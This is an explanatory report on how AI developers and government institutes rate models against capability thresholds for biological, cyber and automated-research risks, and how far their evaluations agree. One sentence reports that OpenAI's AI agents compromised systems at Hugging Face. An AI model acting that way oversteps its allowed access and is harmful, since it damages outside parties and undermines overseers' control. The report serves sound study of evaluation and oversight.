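# Joint classification of AI capability thresholds: how several parties agree on a rating, and what agreement costs

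## What does it mean to rate a model against a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which its developer must apply stronger safeguards or halt work. A typical threshold is reached when a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. A rating is the decision that a given model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their thresholds in a policy known as a safety framework, and each rates its own models. In joint classification, several parties with separate interests or separate evidence issue one rating together. The parties might be a developer, a government institute and an independent testing organisation, or two competing developers.

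Companies' shared commitment to set thresholds dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. They promised to publish how they would test their models for severe risks, and at what point a risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.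 Both the law and the code let developers decide where to set the thresholds.

### Why ability, and why in advance

A developer could instead set a compute threshold, which is based on the number of computing operations used to train a model and is easier to measure than capability. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute is a rough proxy for danger. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry association of leading developers, recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

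A risk threshold limits expected harm directly, by specifying a probability and a size of harm, such as a number of deaths. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for advanced AI. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and are easier to measure than risk.

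A capability threshold covers what a model can do, but not who will use it or how well the safeguards work, so a model can be above the threshold and still pose little danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but also called it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

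Developers set the wording of a threshold before they have the model, for two reasons. The first is that safeguards take time to build. A company cannot add protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in the week before release. The second is accountability. A company with a finished product and a launch date has an interest in finding the product safe, and a published threshold makes it harder to invent a standard that the product meets.

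The public knows Anthropic's capability thresholds in advance, but mostly not the tests for them. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company adds that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

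### One rating from start to finish

Rating a model against the biological threshold begins with a threat model, a plausible pathway from the AI model to a catastrophe. Specialists ask who would attempt an attack, what skills they would have, and which steps they would normally fail at. They might conclude that novices can find the literature but fail in the laboratory.

The developer then has to put the threshold into words. Anthropic's covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Whether a model meets this threshold depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted and what the help is measured against. OpenAI, for example, compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

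Next come the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, describes three approaches, which differ mainly in cost and in how much they can prove:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one on standard benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe, the developer can stop there.
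- A bottleneck assessment tests for the particular ability that experts think stands between an attacker and success. Here that would mean checking whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols.
- A threat simulation has novices carry out a long stretch of the attack in simulated form, some with the model and some without, and compares how often each group succeeds.

In principle, a developer would move down this list only as far as it had to, but companies often run several kinds at once.

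A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the tester did not try hard to elicit it. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. It includes distinguishing a model that cannot answer from one that refuses to. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Testers had not always let the model reason step by step, or sampled many answers and kept the best. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but the episode shows how easily two competent teams could get different scores from the same model.

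The last step is to judge what the test results mean, because no score is equivalent to "significantly help". In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, which put it above the company's first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1. Anthropic placed it below the second, CB-2, which a model reaches when it can stand in for rare expert talent. Anthropic was less comfortable with its February 2026 decision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

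Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company could not rule out cyber capabilities at Critical, the higher of its two levels. A rating is precautionary when a developer treats a model as above the threshold only because it cannot rule that out.

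Developers choose safeguards based on the rating. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic uses safeguards that include automatic classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, bounties for people who find ways round them, and security controls against theft. The rating also affects the release condition, meaning whether a model goes to the public, to vetted customers or only to the developer's own staff. Anthropic gives only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in sensitive domains. Some frameworks tie a fixed set of safeguards to each threshold, while others also require an assessment of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

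### Three frameworks and who decides

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and the fourth covers automated research and development. Older material refers to the company's "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy assigned one of these levels of safeguards to each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company has used the term only for protections it already maintains. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to carrying out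 the industry recommendations on its own.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final determination. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the same risk. Outside reviewers may see an unredacted risk report and publish their disagreement, but they have no vote.

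OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during its development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that also approves the threat models. In May 2026 the company published a separate document to comply with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

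The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) are called Critical Capability Levels. The company derives each by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum ability a model would need to follow one. Version 3.1 also added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels. According to ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in company policies, a designated internal body must approve a safety case (a written argument that the model is safe enough) before broad deployment. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the new governance section is thin and that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

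All three companies, then, keep the final decision in-house. They differ in how much they let outsiders see of it.

### Sharing the wording, the test, the evidence or the rating

People who call for "common thresholds" or "shared evaluations" can mean quite different things. Parties can share any of the following:

1. the wording of the threshold;
2. the test procedure, including the tasks, the scoring and the amount of elicitation;
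3. the evidence, meaning the results and whatever else bears on the model's abilities;
4. the rating.

Proposals for a common floor, a minimum threshold that each developer may tighten but not loosen, cover the wording and the procedure. Joint classification requires agreement on the rating itself, and parties who agree on everything else can still disagree on that.

Suppose a hypothetical model called Heron is being rated by its developer, a government institute and an independent evaluator. All three agree that Heron is above the threshold if it can significantly help a person with basic technical training produce a known biological agent. They also agree on one test, in which sixty volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory protocol that resembles the dangerous one. Thirty volunteers have Heron, and the other thirty have only the internet. Twelve succeed in the Heron group and six in the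 internet group. All three parties receive the same data.

The success rate doubled from 20% to 40%, but with so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 3 to plus 43 percentage points. The developer rates Heron below the threshold because the interval includes zero, so the study has not shown that Heron helps. The institute points out that the interval also includes a very large effect. It rates Heron above the threshold because the study has not shown that the model is safe. The independent evaluator is willing to accept that the doubling is real, but still rates Heron below the threshold because the volunteers started with materials already on the bench, which it thinks real novices would fail to obtain.

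More data would help resolve part of the disagreement. With six hundred volunteers and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 13 to 27 points, and the developer could no longer say that Heron might not help at all. It could still say that the help was not "significant". The independent evaluator would not change its view, since its doubt is about what the test left out. Beyond Heron itself, the developer and the institute disagree about who must prove what when the evidence is weak.

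In 2026, Anthropic and METR published different accounts of where models stood against Anthropic's threshold for automated research, although they used the same definition and much the same evidence. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines that as two years' worth of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had the private version of the report, along with extensive other non-public data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the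 view that the threshold had not been crossed.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. In the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows for a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. But two evaluators could disagree completely just because one was rating the model and the other the company's trajectory.

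If parties can share the same words, tests and data and still rate a model differently, then a joint rating needs some further agreement, and they will have to give something up to reach it. Two questions follow. What do the parties, and the public that relies on them, gain and lose when one joint judgement replaces several separate ones? And can competing developers take part in making that judgement?

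## How far do the leading developers' thresholds agree?

The leading developers largely agree on which dangers to watch for, but they agree less on how much capability is too much. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold.

METR's December 2025 comparison covered twelve developers' policies. Nine had capability thresholds, eleven had measures to protect model weights and all twelve had safeguards on deployment. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven developers committed to testing that would bring out a model's full abilities. METR lists eleven of the policies as covering biological or chemical weapons, ten as covering cyberattacks (not counting Cohere's, which mentions only malware) and six as covering automated AI research.

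Counts like these treat two policies as alike if both mention cyberattacks, even if one developer would add safeguards long before the other. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic is among the ten developers counted for cyberattacks only because METR read a version of its policy that the company replaced two months later.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds. No developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most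 used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition.

The grades compare what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, with practices that aviation has had decades to develop. They also don't measure agreement directly. But nobody can show that two thresholds match if neither has a measurable condition, and the 39% suggests that no company yet has a well-specified threshold for the others to adopt.

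The table compares the main thresholds of three developers. Anthropic's wording is from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is in force. OpenAI's is from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026. Google DeepMind's biological and cyber wording is from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has since replaced it and keeps critical levels in all three areas.

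| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", adding "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", adding "expected harm at severe scale" |
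| Automated AI research | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or double the pace of AI progress | A category called "AI Self-improvement", with High and Critical levels | Capabilities that may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" |

### The biological consensus

The case that developers agree is strongest for biology. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), the Frontier Model Forum described an "emerging consensus" among developers and the wider biosafety community. The thresholds of six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold when it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert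 uplift", where uplift is the extra ability a person gains from the model.

The claim is a fair description of the wording, but the Forum itself pointed out several places where the six companies might rate the same model differently. Every company qualified the uplift with an imprecise word: "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

The developers also measured uplift from different baselines. OpenAI used the tools of 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a laboratory procedure with 2021 tools, 25% with the AI models already on the market, and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline and 5 by Amazon's. Both approaches are defensible, because a fixed year prevents a developer from excusing a series of small increases by comparing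 each model only with the previous one, while a moving baseline measures what the developer's own model adds to the danger.

The companies don't agree on who counts as a non-expert either. Someone with an undergraduate science degree has a "basic technical background" under Anthropic's threshold, but Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor. Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps a medium-skilled actor with a known weapon, and Critical, its top level, if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone less skilled. OpenAI rates a model High, the lower of its two levels, if it helps a novice with a known weapon.

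The thresholds also differ in the outcome they require. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that enables novices to create a known threat. Anthropic's current threshold also requires that the novices could deploy the weapon and that it has serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that enabled novices to produce a known threat but not to deploy it would cross OpenAI's threshold, though arguably not Anthropic's.

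Developers have since changed some of the wording behind the consensus. The Forum quoted a Google DeepMind threshold about helping a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols. By that September, the company had replaced it with the expected-harm wording in the table. Anthropic has dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its lower threshold and no longer gives a baseline year for it.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described capability thresholds as "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to the news report *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In the current version, Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

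The Forum recommended using the biological threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards, and basing that decision on several kinds of evidence. The shared wording may be good enough for deciding when to assess a model further, but it is much weaker support for the claim that two companies' ratings mean the same thing.

### Automated AI research

The thresholds for automated research look less alike in wording, but they may be easier to reconcile. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other route is the doubled pace of AI progress on which Anthropic and METR differed, but it counts only if Anthropic also finds it plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than extra staff or computing power.

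Google DeepMind also allows its staff to use the company's own rate of progress as evidence of whether its models are speeding up AI research. It doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so its staff would be among the first to notice a speedup. Tests for weapons-related abilities, by contrast, have to be conservative, because an attacker might put more work into eliciting those abilities than the company did in testing.

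In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) think that a minimum threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress would already cover all three companies' wording. For biology, where the wording is most similar, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical minimum. Similar wording therefore does not reliably show where developers could agree on a measurement.

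One drawback of using a measure of progress for joint classification is that much of the evidence is inside the company. An outside evaluator can test a model without knowing how many experiments the developer ran last month, but it can't calculate the developer's rate of progress from those tests.

OpenAI's two policies divide up the dangers differently. The risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document, cover cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with no separate tier for AI self-improvement. Two parties comparing OpenAI's thresholds with another developer's would first need to agree on which OpenAI document to use.

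### What a model can do and how much harm it adds

OpenAI bases its High threshold for cyber on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on the consequences. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It meets Google DeepMind's if it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

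Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. A model can make a big difference to one part of an attack without changing expected harm much.

Suppose attackers spend $1 million on each attack on an electricity company: $200,000 to break into the network, and $800,000 on malware that can damage the equipment and people who understand how the equipment works. They make ten attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success does $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A new model can then find and exploit the network's vulnerabilities by itself, which meets OpenAI's description of High. The cost of an attack falls by a fifth, attackers make twelve attempts a year, and expected harm rises to $120 million. If "severe scale" meant an extra $1 billion a year, this $20 million increase would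 be far below Google DeepMind's threshold.

Conversely, a model that designed the malware but left the break-in to humans would cut the cost by 80%. It might add far more harm, even though it couldn't break into anything.

For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind worked with specialists to estimate what each step of several high-impact attacks would cost and how far foreseeable AI could reduce that cost.

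The two kinds of threshold require different evidence. To rate a model by ability, an evaluator mainly needs the model and a good test. To rate it by added harm, the evaluator also has to estimate how many attackers there are, what limits them now, and how well their targets defend themselves. Two evaluators could agree on every test score and still disagree about these estimates. The harm rating can also change while the model stays the same, if defenders improve or more attackers appear.

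Anterola and colleagues still consider the two cyber thresholds close enough to reconcile, because both describe help with large-scale attacks on defended targets. They propose converting each threshold into expected annual harm. They found no counterpart to OpenAI's higher level, Critical, at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

### The April 2026 case

One public test of cyber ability requires an AI agent to break into a simulated corporate network and work through it in 32 steps. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly completed all the steps in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few runs, two equally able models would show a gap that wide about one time in six, but there was no sign that Mythos Preview was the weaker model.

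OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity. Anthropic had no corresponding rating because its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of the policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but described the threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the category. That same month, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Anthropic, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an industry consensus on core cyber thresholds was emerging.

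Anthropic still took precautions with the more capable model, Mythos Preview, despite a gap in its policy. The model's *System Card* included tests of cyber skills alongside the tests that the policy covered. Instead of putting the model on general sale, the company gave access to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A web summary of the card, *Section 1*, records that partners could use the model only for defensive work, and that Anthropic restricted access because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because the policy required it. Anthropic later wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", though its policy contained no such threshold for cyber.

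Anthropic did impose the restrictions, but outsiders could not have predicted them from the rules published in that policy. Nobody could tell from the decision how the company would treat its next model, or whether a rival with similar results should do the same.

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no cyber threshold, but the company may have cyber criteria elsewhere. It has a separate framework for legal compliance, with its own tiers for at least some risks, including harmful manipulation.

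### The autumn 2026 ratings

By September the cyber ratings had moved further apart. In August, OpenAI had been unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that it did, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the rating when the model came out two days later. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cyber.

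A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have contaminated the result, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on those, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened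 operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Rating these striking results still took judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples come from browser software and an operating system. Another evaluator could have accepted the same results but asked for results on more targets before agreeing to a Critical rating.

The rating changed how OpenAI worked. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools once it decided, on August 7, that the model might be Critical. Many research tasks stayed on hold until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, so the rating was not the only cause of the slowdown: the pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents compromised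 systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

Anthropic released a new model on the same day that OpenAI announced the Critical rating. The model has two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any the company had released. The card's summary places the model on Anthropic's biological scale but doesn't give it a cyber level.

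Anthropic again applied safeguards without a cyber threshold. The public version, Fable 5.1, has classifiers that block potentially risky cyber exchanges, and the company deliberately set them to also catch some harmless requests. All users can still search source code for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic both used ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so some of their evidence overlapped. But a government or customer could not infer from OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 met the same threshold, because Anthropic had not set one and OpenAI's rating also relied on expert work beyond the benchmarks.

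For Google DeepMind, the comparison has to use an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold but not its Critical Capability Level. Reaching an alert threshold is an early warning that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then examines how close the model is to the critical level. If it is "still distant" and the risk remains acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold as part of its response. The company's Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical ones, cover weapons and AI research but not cyber.

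Google DeepMind and OpenAI would require different precautions even if they gave a model matching ratings. Google DeepMind's framework would require the company to secure the weights of a model that reached the critical cyber level, but would require deployment safeguards only for external release. OpenAI's Critical rating requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

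## Do independent evaluators get the same result from the same model?

Independent evaluators often get different results from the same model at first. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted the same cyber threshold, their ratings would be comparable only if different evaluators got similar results from the same model. The best evidence comes from government institutes. In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school arithmetic problems, and their scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points until they checked one another's code.

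All three belong to a network of ten members, which also includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the same test |
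|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Arithmetic, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | The US, UK and Singapore each ran the first two |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking skills (Mistral Large only) | Singapore ran the safeguard tests in all ten languages; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| July 2025 | Two for each part, anonymised | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking skills | The UK, EU and Australia ran the hacking tests, varying different settings |

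In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance covers elicitation and how to keep settings and scoring comparable. The network does not appear to have published a fourth joint test.

None of the exercises rated a model against a capability threshold. The third was mainly meant to improve testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). So the exercises can't show how often institutes would disagree on a rating, but they show where disagreements come from.

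### Code, settings and prompts

The arithmetic test in the 2024 pilot was GSM8K, a standard set of word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore.

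The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs extracted the final number in different ways. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the model hits the length limit before it reaches the number, or if the program fails to find the number. After they aligned their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank to 1.6 points.

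An institute working alone might never have noticed the problem, because 89.9% is a perfectly plausible score.

The reading-comprehension test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes deliberately used different prompts on this test. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test, and the model scored 82.7.

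The institutes varied the prompts deliberately, so the 9.4-point spread doesn't measure how much their scores would have differed by accident. But all three prompts were reasonable ways to run the test, and there was no bug to fix. To agree on a score, the institutes would have had to agree on how much elicitation to do. Tests for dangerous capabilities need to be conservative, so for those the institutes would have reason to use the highest score.

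The UK reported its score with a margin of error of 0.4 points, and the US with a margin of 0.3. These margins cover only chance variation within one set-up, so someone who saw only the British result could not have told from it that another competent team could score the same model more than nine points higher.

Testing an AI agent involves more settings, because the agent uses tools and takes many steps. In the hacking part of the July 2025 exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on 119 tasks from the public benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant effect from changing the agent's instructions or removing a single tool. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's. An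 evaluator who used the same temperature for both models could therefore have underrated one of them.

The two published accounts of the exercise differ on which model that was. Seah and colleagues name Model E throughout, while AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary, names Model F. The summary probably swaps the labels.

Both models also ran into faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill or was held up by a fault in the test.

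The problem gets worse as tests become more realistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents together, introduces "a lot more sources of variance".

### Grading

Whether an agent behaved safely is often a matter of judgement, unlike whether an arithmetic answer is correct. Evaluators increasingly leave that judgement to another AI model because people can't read thousands of transcripts.

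In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models' safeguards worked equally well in different languages. The automated grader's results looked fairly similar across languages. But native speakers who reviewed the answers disagreed with the grader in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

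In the July 2025 exercise, two AI models and people from the participating institutes graded transcripts of agents. Depending on the language, the first model disagreed with the human verdict of pass or fail in 15% to 36% of cases (about 23% on average), and the second in 23% to 41% (about 28% on average).

Disagreement on that scale could change a rating. Human graders passed one of the agents on an average of 46% of tasks. A grader that disagreed with them on 23% of tasks could pass the same agent on anywhere from 23% to 69%, depending on which way the disagreements went. The two AI graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so an evaluator could not correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount.

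Some disagreements were plain mistakes by the AI graders, such as classifying a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others came from unclear rules. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

The human verdicts were also inconsistent. Annotators disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some tasks had no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others readily marked difficult ones "not applicable". *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators in the February exercise occasionally changed their verdict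 when they saw the same prompt a second time.

### The computing budget

Evaluators limit how long an agent can work on a task, usually by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2025 the choice of cap hardly seemed to matter, because doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the harder benchmark, but it was using them unproductively, and raising the cap didn't help.

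That result did not carry over to newer models. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 with much larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An institute that still relied on the 2025 finding would have stopped its tests too early.

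AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the horizon for the most capable models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring could therefore report time horizons that differ by a factor of about seven if one allowed 2.5 million tokens and the other 50 million.

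The budget can also change which of two models looks better, or by how much, because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. The budget matters less in some fields. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

One of AISI's hardest tests is "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview attacked in the spring of 2026. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. No model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen no complete attacks, and more runs at that limit would have made the misleading result look more certain.

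There is also no obvious point at which to stop a run. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, and found that performance kept rising with more computing, without a plateau. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI paid about $10 on average, and less than $60 at most, for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, but the cost adds up because evaluators run many tasks many times.

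### What ten runs can show

Evaluators need to repeat runs because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. In the July 2025 exercise, the two models each attempted Intercode's 79 tasks ten times. They succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half the tasks (45 for one model and 39 for the other).

Suppose two evaluators agree that a model crosses a threshold if it completes a simulated attack even once. The model's true success rate is 10%, and each evaluator makes ten runs. The chance that an evaluator sees no success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the chance of at least one success is about 0.65. The evaluators disagree if one sees a success and the other doesn't, which happens with probability

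2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.45.

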